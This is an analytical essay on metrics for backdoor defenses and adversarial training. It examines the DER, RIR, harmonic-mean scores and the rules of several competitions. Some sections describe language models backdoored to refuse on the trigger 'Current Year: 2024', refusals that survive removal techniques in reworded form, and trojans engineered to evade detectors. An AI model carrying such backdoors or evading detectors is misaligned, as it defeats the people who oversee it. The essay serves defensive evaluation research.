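In one attack that Zhu and colleagues tested on Tiny ImageNet, the trigger is supposed to make the model assign each image to the next class. It worked only 27.81% of the time before any defense was applied, so no defense could score above 0.639. FT-SAM reduced ASR to 2.09%, lost 3.75 points of accuracy, and scored 0.610. Against a stronger attack on the same dataset, FT-SAM scored 0.955, even though it left a higher ASR (3.58%) and lost slightly more accuracy (3.91 points).

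This makes averages from different sets of attacks hard to compare. FT-SAM averages 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.922 on Tiny ImageNet, a difference of 0.045 before rounding. The average ceilings are 0.979 and 0.948, so about two thirds of the difference reflects how strong the attacks were before any defense.

Defenses tested on the same models have the same maximum scores. But the weak attack has less influence on their averages, because a defense that doesn't lower clean accuracy scores between 0.50 and 0.64 against it, compared with between 0.50 and almost 1 against a strong attack. Dividing the drop in ASR by the initial ASR would put the attacks on one scale, although the result would be very noisy for an attack that barely works.

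An average can also hide a complete failure. Iwahana and colleagues tested FT-SAM on traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, with these results:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after FT-SAM | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.500 |
| Blend | 99.50% | 60.78% | 0.694 |
| Trojan | 100.00% | 43.53% | 0.782 |
| IAB | 97.22% | 0.23% | 0.985 |
| WaNet | 97.07% | 0.01% | 0.985 |
| Lira | 99.91% | 0.00% | 0.998 |

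The average DER is 0.824. A defense that left ASR at about 34% for every attack, without reducing accuracy, would have the same average. However, an attacker who knows that the defender uses FT-SAM can choose BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, and succeed every time. The lowest DER in the table is therefore more useful to a defender than the average, unless the defender has reason to expect all six attacks equally often.

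### BackdoorBench and the case for one number

DER spread through BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defenses and test results. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 20 attacks and 32 defenses. The paper reports results for 11,492 attack-defense pairings across four datasets, four kinds of model and five poisoning rates. It calls the score the "defense effectiveness rate" but uses the same formula.

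The best argument for DER is the number of results to compare. Each setting has 12 attacks and 16 defenses, which gives 192 pairs of accuracy and ASR, too many to take in from a table. Wu and colleagues instead print a grid in which each cell's color represents a DER. The grid quickly shows that most defenses work against BadNets, that an old attack called Blended still resists most of them on all four datasets, and that most defenses do much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three.

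DER also measures each defense against the model it started from, so a defense isn't penalized for damage the attack had already done to accuracy. It needs only four numbers, which almost every paper on backdoor defenses reports. Its exchange rate is always 1, so readers who object to the rate know exactly what they are objecting to, whereas the harmonic mean's rate changes from one model to the next.

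In practice, the accuracy term often makes little difference. Wu and colleagues also plot clean accuracy against ASR for each pairing, and most pairings have about the same accuracy as the undefended models. When accuracy hardly changes, DER is close to one half plus half the drop in ASR, so it ranks defenses of one model almost exactly as ASR does. The accuracy term matters for the minority of defenses that seriously reduce accuracy, and the plot shows that loss much more clearly than the score does.

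In a grid colored by DER, two CIFAR-10 results from Zhu and colleagues would look nearly the same. Against BadNets, a defense called AC left a model with 48.84% accuracy and an ASR of 16.57%, for a DER of 0.671. Against the Input-aware attack, ordinary fine-tuning left a model with 93.00% accuracy and an ASR of 65.85%, for a DER of 0.657. A plot of accuracy against ASR would place the two results far apart, making it clear that the first defense ruined the classifier and the second left most of the backdoor in place.

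The same limits apply to the poor scores on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test defenses on larger datasets. But the grid alone doesn't show whether the scores fell because more of the backdoor remained, because the defenses reduced accuracy more, or because some attacks were weaker from the start.

### Whether triggered inputs recover

DER counts an attack as defeated when the model stops predicting the attacker's target class, even if the new prediction is also wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy on the triggered images. ASR and robust accuracy sum to at most 1, and the remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to another wrong class.

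Wu and colleagues treat a small remainder as a sign that a defense restores correct answers, which works only when ASR is low. An undefended model with an ASR of 100% also has a remainder of zero, even though it has restored no correct answers.

They find that the remainder grows with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). Their explanation is that the right class is harder to recover when there are more classes. Ordinary mistakes probably account for much of the increase. A clean model of the kind they plot is only 57.81% accurate on Tiny ImageNet. Even if a defense made the trigger harmless, such a model would still get about 42% of triggered images wrong, and most of those would count toward the remainder. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the remainder is larger on GTSRB than on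 CIFAR-10 even though clean models are more accurate on GTSRB.

Wu and colleagues also propose a second composite score, the robust improvement rate, or RIR, which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy:

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{gain in robust accuracy}) - \max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

For the ten-class model above, with 92% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%, robust accuracy starts at zero. The two scores then compare as follows:

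| After the defense | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images fully recover | 92% | 0% | 92% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Triggered images mostly go to other wrong classes | 92% | 0% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| The model always answers one non-target class | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| No change | 92% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

RIR separates the first two rows, which DER can't do, and puts the useless classifier well below the undefended model. It keeps DER's other problems. Gains in clean accuracy still don't raise the score, and a one-point gain in robust accuracy still offsets a one-point loss in clean accuracy. The maximum score also still varies, though now mainly with how accurate the model can be. On Tiny ImageNet, a defense that raised robust accuracy from zero to a clean model's 57.81% would score only 0.79.

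The max term can also hide harm. In the earlier example of a defense that garbles images, ASR fell from 25% to 5% and robust accuracy fell from 60% to 40%. If clean accuracy stays the same, DER is 0.60, which suggests a small improvement, and RIR is 0.50, the same as for doing nothing, so the loss is visible only in the robust accuracy itself.

### When a language model rephrases the planted answer

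Another problem with language models is that a planted answer can come back in different words. An informal re-test of two published removal techniques found that this had a large effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been trained to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained the words "Current Year: 2024". The original test counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained that exact phrase.

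The first technique disables attention heads, the parts of the model that seem to carry the backdoor. With 32 heads disabled in the Llama model, the exact-phrase ASR on 256 new prompts fell from 99.61% to 65.23%. But 58 of the replies were variations on the phrase, such as "We are sorry", and ASR was still about 99% when the re-test counted every refusal. Disabling heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests, which reduced their utility.

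The second technique subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's internal activity at one layer. At layer 20 of the Llama model, it brought the exact-phrase ASR below 5%, but 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which differs from the planted phrase by two words. If utility on ordinary prompts stayed the same, DER would be at least 0.97 with exact matching, but at most 0.65 if that reply also counted as a success for the attacker.

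The re-test also used a recovery measure, which compares the share of good answers after removal with the share expected without the trigger:

$$\text{behavioral ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{expected share of good answers}}$$

At the best layer by this measure, 30.47% of the Llama model's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.63%. That gives a behavioral ASR of 53.6%, so the technique removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect, versus 95% by exact matching. For the Qwen model, the figures were 28% and 75%. The best layer also depended on the measure. In the Llama model, layer 20 had the lowest exact-phrase ASR, but layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

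Another language model sorted the answers into good and bad. In a human check of 280 answers, it was about 95% accurate, so grading errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The re-test covered only one kind of backdoor in two fairly small models, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. For example, when a backdoor makes an image classifier choose the label "truck", the output can't be reworded.

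### A misprinted formula

Researchers continued to use DER in 2025 and 2026, though not always under the same name. Iwahana and colleagues call it the "Defense Efficacy Rate" and print this formula in their paper of November 2025:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ASR} + 1)}{2}$$

The stated range of the Defense Effectiveness Rating is 0 to 1, but this version of the formula gives values from −1 to 0.5, whichever way Δ is read. The two terms are swapped, and the 1 has moved inside the second term. If Δ means a drop, a perfect defense against an attack with an ASR of 100% scores −1. If Δ means the value after the defense minus the value before, the perfect defense scores 0 and doing nothing scores −0.5.

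The error seems to be only in the printed formula. For FT-SAM against BadNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.81% to 92.85% and ASR from 100% to 2.78%. The usual formula gives 0.981, which matches the published table, while the printed one gives −0.98 if Δ means a decrease. Anyone who copied the printed formula into new code would get wrong scores, but the published comparisons are not affected.

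Their own defense estimates how a trigger changes the model's internal activity and then trains the model to ignore that change. They report that it has a substantially higher DER than competing defenses on traffic signs. Their table supports this for most of the competitors, but a defense called SAU averages 0.986 and theirs averages 0.980. SAU leaves an ASR of 0.09%, compared with 2.39% for theirs, while their models are 1.09 points more accurate. SAU scores higher with an exchange rate of 1, but theirs would be better for someone who values a point of accuracy at three points of ASR.

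### Choosing a threshold by DER

FT-SAM and most of the other defenses above repair the model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, leave the model unchanged and try to detect triggered inputs when they arrive. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. The loss on ordinary inputs tends to rise and fall with the loss on a set of trusted inputs, but this correlation is weaker for triggered inputs, presumably because the model processes them differently.

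The method gives each input a score, and a threshold determines which inputs are suspicious enough to reject. Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean image as an error and a rejected triggered image as a failed attack, so a stricter threshold lowers both accuracy and ASR. They choose the threshold with the highest DER and do the same for two rival detectors, STRIP and TeCo.

The evaluation used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The best proposed method that judges each input separately averages 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best of the seven rival defenses. A version that compares all the test inputs with one another reaches 0.972.

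The paper names no separate data for choosing the threshold. Computing DER requires triggered images, and the only ones it lists are in the evaluation set. The trusted images and those used to guide the random changes are all clean. The thresholds were therefore almost certainly chosen on the same images that produced the final scores. A real defender doesn't have the trigger and couldn't find these thresholds, so the results show what the detectors could achieve with an ideal threshold.

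This choice also protects the detectors from low scores. A detector can use a threshold that rejects nothing, which gives 0.50, and none of the tuned detectors falls below that in any of the 25 tests. The five other defenses have fixed settings, and their results come from the BackdoorBench leaderboard. One of them, ABL, scores as low as 0.020. If ABL could also be turned off whenever it would score below 0.50, its average would rise from 0.669 to about 0.75.

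The comparison with STRIP is fairer, because Keenan and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way. Their method's lead of 0.095 is good evidence that it separates triggered from clean images better than STRIP does, but weaker evidence that a deployed system would beat a defense such as ANP, which averages 0.800 without such tuning.

For actual use, Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that the detector rejects a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%. This would lower a model's accuracy from 92% by about 4.6 points if the rejected images were no harder to classify than the rest. A detector that caught every triggered image would then have a DER of 0.977 against an attack with an ASR of 100%. Scores for their detector at such a threshold would be more useful to a defender than scores at the best threshold.

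They also find that every method has a higher DER when more of the training data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their best single-input method averages only 0.63, and the version that compares inputs averages 0.70. Keenan and colleagues take this to mean that detection is hardest at low rates. That may be true, but Wu and colleagues found that undefended ASR mostly rises with the poisoning rate, which also raises the highest possible DER. If an undefended attack at the 0.1% rate succeeded 40% of the time, the highest possible DER would be 0.70.

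DER and RIR also differ for detectors, which can stop an attack without recovering the correct label. A detector that rejects every triggered image and no clean ones has a DER of 1.00 against an attack with an ASR of 100%, but its RIR is 0.50 because none of the rejected images gets a correct label. DER is more appropriate when a person then looks at the rejected images, since little is lost, but a car that has to read a road sign immediately needs the right answer, which makes RIR the better measure.

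Keenan and colleagues found errors in the leaderboard data. For three attacks on Tiny ImageNet, it lists identical accuracies and ASRs at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%, which suggests that someone entered the same results twice. They also could not reproduce the listed ASRs for BadNets and left that attack out. They could find these problems because BackdoorBench publishes the accuracy, the ASR and the models. Their own table of results for each attack lists only DERs, so a reader can't tell how much accuracy their detector lost to reach a DER of 0.928.

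## Competition rules that merge or separate the two measurements

A paper can report a composite score next to its components so that readers can judge the formula, but competition organizers have to choose a rule in advance, and entrants tune their work to it. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest in removing backdoors from language models, ranked entrants by a composite score, but its organizers published two different formulas for that score.

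The Anti-BAD Challenge accompanied the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Entrants had to suppress backdoors in models without the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. The contest's *Call for Participation* (2025) lists three tracks: text generation in English, classification in English, and classification in more than 35 languages. Each track had two tasks, and for each task the organizers supplied several models that they had poisoned by different, undisclosed methods. Teams ran their defended models on the test inputs and uploaded the answers for scoring.

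### Which formula the organizers used

In the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, the organizers define the overall score as clean utility minus attack success rate (ASR). On the results page of February 18, 2026, they describe the scores as the geometric mean of utility and "backdoor mitigation". They don't define mitigation there, so the calculations below use the natural reading, 1 − ASR.

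The published scores are almost certainly geometric means, because they appear directly below that description. The difference formula was still on the site in March, so it is probably an early plan that nobody updated. The Anti-BAD Challenge's pages also have conflicting submission limits. Its *Competition Rules* allow five submissions per track in the test phase, while its *Starter Kit* allows 14 in total. It is unclear when the organizers changed the formula. The same description covers the standings for the development phase, which ended on January 31, but the organizers could have recalculated those later.

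The scores are weak evidence of which formula was used. None of the 162 task scores in the two tables is negative, although utility minus ASR would be negative for an entry that left a strong backdoor in place. But most entries did well enough to score above zero under either formula. The scores of exactly zero are also inconclusive, because teams could skip tasks. One team has 54.36 on one task and 0.00 on the other five, apparently because it didn't submit entries for those five.

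The organizers had originally planned to rank teams within each track and then combine the ranks, but the published order follows the plain average of the six task scores. If a team's track score is the average of its two tasks and the track ranks are added up, trkosire would have moved from fifth place to third with a total of 10, ahead of the published third-place team, ptrcklv, with 12. AIST_ICT (8) and UNIST (9) would still have come first and second.

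Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead. AIST_ICT was sixth in text generation, where trailing the best team by half a point would put it five ranks lower. In English classification, leading the next team by almost eight points would put it only one rank higher.

### How the two formulas differ

In a hypothetical competition, an entry called Gentle preserves the model's utility but leaves much of the backdoor, while another called Harsh removes more of the backdoor but damages the model.

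| Entry | Utility | ASR | Utility minus ASR | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 95% | 35% | 0.60 | 0.786 |
| Harsh | 79% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.795 |

Gentle wins on the difference and Harsh on the geometric mean, which favors entries whose two parts are close together.

The geometric mean is zero if either part is zero. A model with perfect utility and an ASR of 100% scores zero, and so does a model that never responds to the trigger because it produces only nonsense. This is stricter than the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which gives 0.50 to a defense that does nothing. But in classification, a useless model rarely has a utility of zero. With two equally common classes, a model that always outputs the non-target label has a utility of 50% and an ASR of 0%, so its geometric mean is 0.71.

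The geometric mean also rises steeply near zero. For a model with 92% utility, lowering ASR from 100% to 99% raises the score from 0 to 0.096, while lowering it from 2% to 1% adds only about 0.005. If the score were utility minus ASR, each change would add 0.01. A team that wants to raise its average over six tasks therefore gains most from a small improvement on a task where its defense fails completely, even though an attacker would hardly notice the change.

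### Would the other formula have changed the result?

The organizers published only the combined scores, but those are enough to show that AIST_ICT would also have won on the difference, provided that the organizers still averaged the six tasks. Write $U$ for utility, $M$ for 1 − ASR and $G$ for their geometric mean. Then

$$G \;\le\; \frac{U+M}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1+G^2}{2}$$

The plain mean equals $G$ when the two parts are equal. For a given $G$, it is largest when the parts are as far apart as possible, with one at 1 and the other at $G^2$. The plain mean ranks entries in the same order as the difference. Applying these limits to each task and averaging gives the possible range for each entry:

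| Entry | Published score | Lowest possible plain mean | Highest possible plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT | 90.98 | 90.98 | 91.62 |
| Clean reference model | 87.45 | 87.45 | 88.55 |
| UNIST | 87.07 | 87.07 | 88.29 |
| ptrcklv | 86.76 | 86.76 | 88.07 |
| ibaharul | 83.85 | 83.85 | 85.53 |

AIST_ICT's lowest possible value is above every other entry's highest. UNIST and ptrcklv might have swapped places, but no other team could have reached the top three. The formula mattered little at the top because the two parts of a high score can't differ much. For example, with a utility of 95% and an ASR of 15%, the plain mean of utility and 1 − ASR is 0.900 and the geometric mean is 0.899.

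The original plan to combine ranks could have changed the winner. AIST_ICT's lead over UNIST would have been a single rank, and the text generation scores were close enough for the difference formula to reorder several teams.

### Why the winner beat a model with no backdoor

The organizers also scored a clean reference model for each task, trained on data without a backdoor. AIST_ICT averaged 90.98, compared with 87.45 for the reference models, and scored higher on five of the six tasks. A defense can outscore the reference models because they also make mistakes and the formula does not cap scores at their level.

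The clean reference model can have lower utility than a defended model because the teams had several models for each task and could combine them, which often improves accuracy even without an attack. The organizers' own baseline, which averages the weights of the backdoored models, scored 91.20 and 92.87 on the two text-generation tasks, compared with 87.29 and 89.44 for the clean reference. All eight teams with a nonzero score on the first of these tasks also beat the reference.

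Some of a clean model's ordinary mistakes also count toward its ASR, so a two-class model that is 80% accurate has a geometric mean of only about 0.80. A defended model with 86% accuracy and an ASR of 12% would score 0.87. Better classification raises both parts of the score, even if the defense does nothing about the trigger. The second-place team, from UNIST, merged models, filtered suspicious words out of inputs and reduced overconfidence in wrong answers. These techniques could both improve classification and counter the trigger.

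Repeated attempts may have slightly raised the teams' scores relative to the reference. If teams could see their scores during the test phase, luck would tend to raise the best of up to 14 submissions a little, while the reference presumably had one attempt.

The lead over the clean reference was smaller in the development phase, where AIST_ICT scored 93.10 and UNIST 91.54, compared with 90.51 for the reference. The organizers released new models and inputs for the final, and the clean reference's score on the second multilingual task fell from 91.32 in development to 71.14. AIST_ICT scored 76.21 on that task, by far its lowest score in the final, probably more because the task was hard than because its defense was weak.

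### What the combined scores leave open

Because neither part can exceed 1, each must be at least $G^2$. AIST_ICT scored 95.49 on the first English classification task, so its utility there was at least 91.2% and its ASR at most 8.8%. The clean reference scored 88.15, so its ASR was at most 22.3%. Both of these cases fit the published scores:

| Case | AIST_ICT utility | AIST_ICT ASR | Reference utility | Reference ASR |
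|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT's entry is easier to attack | 99.1% | 8% | 78.5% | 1% |
| AIST_ICT's entry is harder to attack | 92.1% | 1% | 91.4% | 15% |

It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that the winning defense made models safer than ones that nobody had attacked.

Low scores are even harder to interpret. In the development phase, trkosire scored 41.07 on the first multilingual task, which could mean perfect utility with an ASR of 83%, or an ASR of zero with a utility of 17%. The team needs to know which, because the first result calls for a stronger defense and the second for one that does less damage to utility. Two more leaderboard columns, for ASR and utility, would have shown this for every entry.

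### A minimum attack success rate

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge kept its measurements separate. One track asked entrants to plant backdoors, also called trojans, that are hard to detect. Each team submitted 200 small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with backdoors that used triggers and target labels the organizers specified. According to the challenge's *Tracks*, the organizers rejected any submission with an average ASR below 97%. They then ranked the rest by how well a fixed set of detectors could tell the backdoored networks from clean ones.

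The organizers measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. They used each submission's highest AUROC across the detectors, so a team couldn't make up for failing against one detector by fooling another.

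The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022) set a minimum attack success rate (ASR) of 97% and gave no credit for exceeding it. If a weaker backdoor is harder to detect, the best strategy is to weaken it until the ASR is just above the minimum. This was easy to do because the organizers gave entrants a script that checked the requirement before submission. The test phase allowed only five submissions, but teams could run the script as often as they liked.

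The limit can therefore decide the winner. Suppose one method produces backdoors with an AUROC of 52% when ASR is 97% and 70% when ASR is 99%, while another has an AUROC of 55% at both. The first method wins if the limit is 97% and loses if it is 99%. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports only AUROCs for the top entries, so it is unclear whether any were close to the limit.

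Averaging loosens the requirement, because a team could submit 190 networks with an ASR of 100% and ten with 40% and still average 97%. Mazeika and colleagues write that the networks must have ASRs above 97%, which would rule this out if it applies to each network. They also measure ASR on a test set where every image carries the trigger, so images that already belong to the target class may make the threshold slightly easier to reach.

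The rules set no minimum for clean accuracy, but one of the three detectors used for the ranking was based on accuracy, so a network that the backdoor had visibly damaged would presumably be easy to identify. This approach makes sense in an attack contest, because an attacker needs clean accuracy only to avoid suspicion. The organizers also don't have to decide how many points of accuracy are worth a point of ASR.

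### A flaw in the ranking measure

The top three teams had maximum AUROCs of 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%, compared with 73.9% for the organizers' own evasive backdoors and 94.1% for standard ones. An AUROC below 50% is not better evasion, because reversing the suspicion scores of a detector with an AUROC of 20% gives a detector with an AUROC of 80%.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gave entrants an incentive to push two of the detectors below 50%. If the accuracy-based detector treated low accuracy as suspicious, a team could have done this by making its backdoored networks more accurate than the clean ones. Two invented submissions show how this could affect the ranking:

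| Submission | AUROCs of the three detectors | Highest AUROC | Highest AUROC if detectors can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance on all three | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Far below chance on two | 49%, 20%, 20% | 49% | 80% |

The organizers' rule ranks the second submission first, although it is much easier to detect. Scoring each detector by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC would fix this. Mazeika and colleagues say that all the winning methods still beat their baseline backdoors after accounting for the problem, but they don't say whether the order of the winners would change.

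The ranking also depended on the detectors chosen. In a final round, teams tried to detect backdoors made with the method of the second-placed team, NJUST. Two teams reached an AUROC of 100%, while MNTD, a detector that NJUST had built its networks to fool, reached 49.8%. Keeping the measurements separate avoided an arbitrary weighting between them, but evading three known detectors was still not a good guide to evading detectors in general.

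### A minimum utility

In SaTML's 2024 language-model contest, defenders tried to stop a model from revealing a secret. Each defense had to pass a utility test, and the organizers then scored it by how many attackers broke it. The utility test ruled out the simplest defense, which is to refuse every request.

A defender has no reason to preserve more utility than the test requires if giving some up makes the secret safer, because a defense that barely passes and stops one more attacker ranks above a much more useful one. Like an exchange rate, the choice of minimum again affects how utility is weighed against security. In the earlier example, only Gentle would qualify with a minimum utility of 90%, but at 75% Harsh would also qualify and would win because its ASR is lower.

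A utility test also has sampling error, which matters most for defenses near the pass mark. Suppose the test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, and a defense would handle 78% of such questions correctly in the long run. Its chance of passing is more than one in three. If the defender gets three attempts, each with new questions, the chance of passing at least once is about three in four. Organizers can reduce this problem by using more questions or allowing fewer attempts.

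Adding questions to a utility test won't help if none of them reveal the defense's faults. For example, a filter that blocks any answer containing a number might protect a numerical code very well and still pass a utility test with no arithmetic, dates or prices, but users would notice the problem immediately. The test needs ordinary requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about passwords or requests to repeat earlier text, because a strict defense is most likely to refuse these.

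The count of successful attackers is an imperfect measure of resistance because it depends on how many people tried. Three breaks in ten attempts give the same count as three in a hundred. The count also doesn't distinguish an attacker who succeeded once after hours of work from one who succeeded immediately. If organizers publish the number of attempts and the measured utility of each accepted defense, readers can check whether a high rank came from a strong defense, a lack of attackers or a model that only just passed.

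## Mean and harmonic mean in adversarial training

Researchers who develop adversarial training, one of the most effective defenses against evasion attacks, choose their own scoring rules, and many rank their methods by the mean or the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. A point of either accuracy raises the mean by the same amount. In typical results, a point of robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean two to seven times as much as a point of clean accuracy, so the two scores can put different methods first.

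### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on the training images. Adversarial training attacks each image first and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked version. In symbols, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)$$

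where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits how much the attack may change an image. The maximum stands for the attack and the minimum for the training. Researchers usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and then brings the image back within the limit. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, use ten such steps and let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

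They report results on CIFAR-10 for MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 93.35%, but AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 43.43% and lowered clean accuracy to 83.87%. A loss of this size is normal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, write that methods without extra training data still typically lose more than 10% in clean accuracy.

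Researchers disagree about the cause. The usual explanation is that adversarial training requires the same answer for every allowed variation of an image, which forces complicated boundaries between the classes and so causes more mistakes on new images. Wang and colleagues blame the labels instead. They attacked models from four kinds of adversarial training and found that, for more than 80% of test images, the attack succeeded against either all four models or none. They infer that some attacked images are too unlike the originals for a model to learn them under the same label.

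Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much an attack changes a model's outputs. In an adversarially trained model, the outputs changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the training already pushes too hard on the difficult images. But an image close to the boundary between two classes needs only a small change to cross it, so the same pattern could appear even if the training did not push too hard.

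Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, retrained selected layers of an ordinary network on attacked images. Retraining only the early layers worked poorly on both ordinary and attacked images, while retraining later layers did less damage. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the network overwrites what it had learned from ordinary images. None of these explanations implies that the trade-off is inevitable, and Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which extra data improved accuracy on both kinds of image.

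### Two formulas with three names

As before, $A$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues rank methods by Weighted Robust Accuracy, or W-Robust, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Gürel, Qi and colleagues:

$$\text{W-Robust} = wA + (1-w)R$$

They set $w$ to 0.5 on the grounds that accuracy and robustness are equally important, so W-Robust is the plain mean.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the Harmonic Robustness Score, or HRS, to compare network designs without adversarial training. It has an adjustable weight $\beta$:

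$$\text{HRS}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,AR}{\beta^2 A + R}$$

They set $\beta$ to 1, which gives the ordinary harmonic mean, $2AR/(A+R)$. In 2024, Gowda and colleagues introduced the same score under the name Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR). The name is misleading because the score is not the ratio of natural (clean) accuracy to robust accuracy.

For the two MobileNet-v2 models, the scores are:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Mean | Harmonic mean |
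|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.35% | 0% | 46.68 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 83.87% | 43.43% | 63.65 | 57.2 |

The adversarially trained model scores higher on both the mean and the harmonic mean. The ordinary model's mean is almost three quarters as high, but its harmonic mean is zero.

### What a point of robust accuracy is worth

The mean's exchange rate is 1. The harmonic mean's rate of $(A/R)^2$ comes from differentiating $H = 2AR/(A+R)$:

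$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial A} = \frac{2R^2}{(A+R)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial R} = \frac{2A^2}{(A+R)^2}$$

Dividing the harmonic mean's derivative with respect to robust accuracy $R$ by its derivative with respect to clean accuracy $A$ gives $(A/R)^2$, which is roughly how many points of clean accuracy a model can lose per point of robust accuracy gained without lowering the harmonic mean. For a model with 84% clean and 50% robust accuracy, this is about 2.8, so losing two points of clean accuracy to gain one point of robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean but lowers the plain mean.

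This difference can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Clean | Robust | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More robust | 84% | 50% | 67.0 | 62.7 |
| More accurate | 88% | 47% | 67.5 | 61.3 |

The more accurate model has four points more clean accuracy and three points less robust accuracy than the other. It is better if a point of robust accuracy is worth less than 4/3 points of clean accuracy. This is true under the mean but not under the harmonic mean.

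With the adjustable weight, the exchange rate becomes $\beta^2(A/R)^2$. This equals 1 when $R/A = \beta$, so $\beta$ is the ratio of robust to clean accuracy at which one more point of either raises the score by the same amount. Devaguptapu and colleagues chose $\beta = 1$ because they had no preference between the two, but that choice makes a point of each count equally only if the model is as accurate under attack as without one. At 84% clean and 50% robust accuracy, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.6.

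The rate also changes with the dataset and the attack. Wang and Liu report these results for the same type of network, ResNet-18, with plain adversarial training (PGD-AT). The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | What the attack limit applies to | Clean | Robust | Clean points per robust point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The overall change to the image | 87.76% | 66.36% | 1.7 |
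| CIFAR-10 | The change to each pixel | 82.92% | 46.74% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | The change to each pixel | 56.56% | 25.02% | 5.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | The change to each pixel | 46.32% | 17.07% | 7.4 |

A researcher who uses the harmonic mean on all three datasets therefore gives robustness more than twice as much weight on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, probably without intending to.

For models without adversarial training, the rate at which the HRS trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy can become extreme. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested DARTS, a network designed by automated search. It had 97.03% clean accuracy and 7.09% robust accuracy against PGD, for an HRS of 13.21. At these values, a small gain in robust accuracy raises the HRS about 187 times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy. The HRS is close to twice the robust accuracy and depends very little on clean accuracy.

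The hand-designed DenseNet-169 had an HRS of 41.06, with a clean accuracy of 94.74% and an accuracy of 26.21% against PGD. Devaguptapu and colleagues describe their choice of PGD for the score as arbitrary, but it matters a great deal here. When the attack is FGSM, which is weaker and takes a single step, DARTS has both higher clean accuracy than DenseNet-169 and higher robust accuracy (58.53% compared with 53.53%). Devaguptapu and colleagues also propose a size-adjusted HRS, in which a network with twice as many parameters needs twice the HRS to tie.

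### Clean errors count twice

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so any image that a model gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. Clean errors therefore lower both accuracies. The adversarially trained MobileNet-v2 divides its test images into three groups, and the mean gives each group a different amount of credit:

| Group | Share of images | Credit per image in the mean |
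|---|---|---|
| Correct even under attack | 43.43% | 1 |
| Correct until attacked | 40.44% | 0.5 |
| Wrong without an attack | 16.13% | 0 |

An image that is wrong without an attack loses a full point of credit, twice as much as one that is merely vulnerable.

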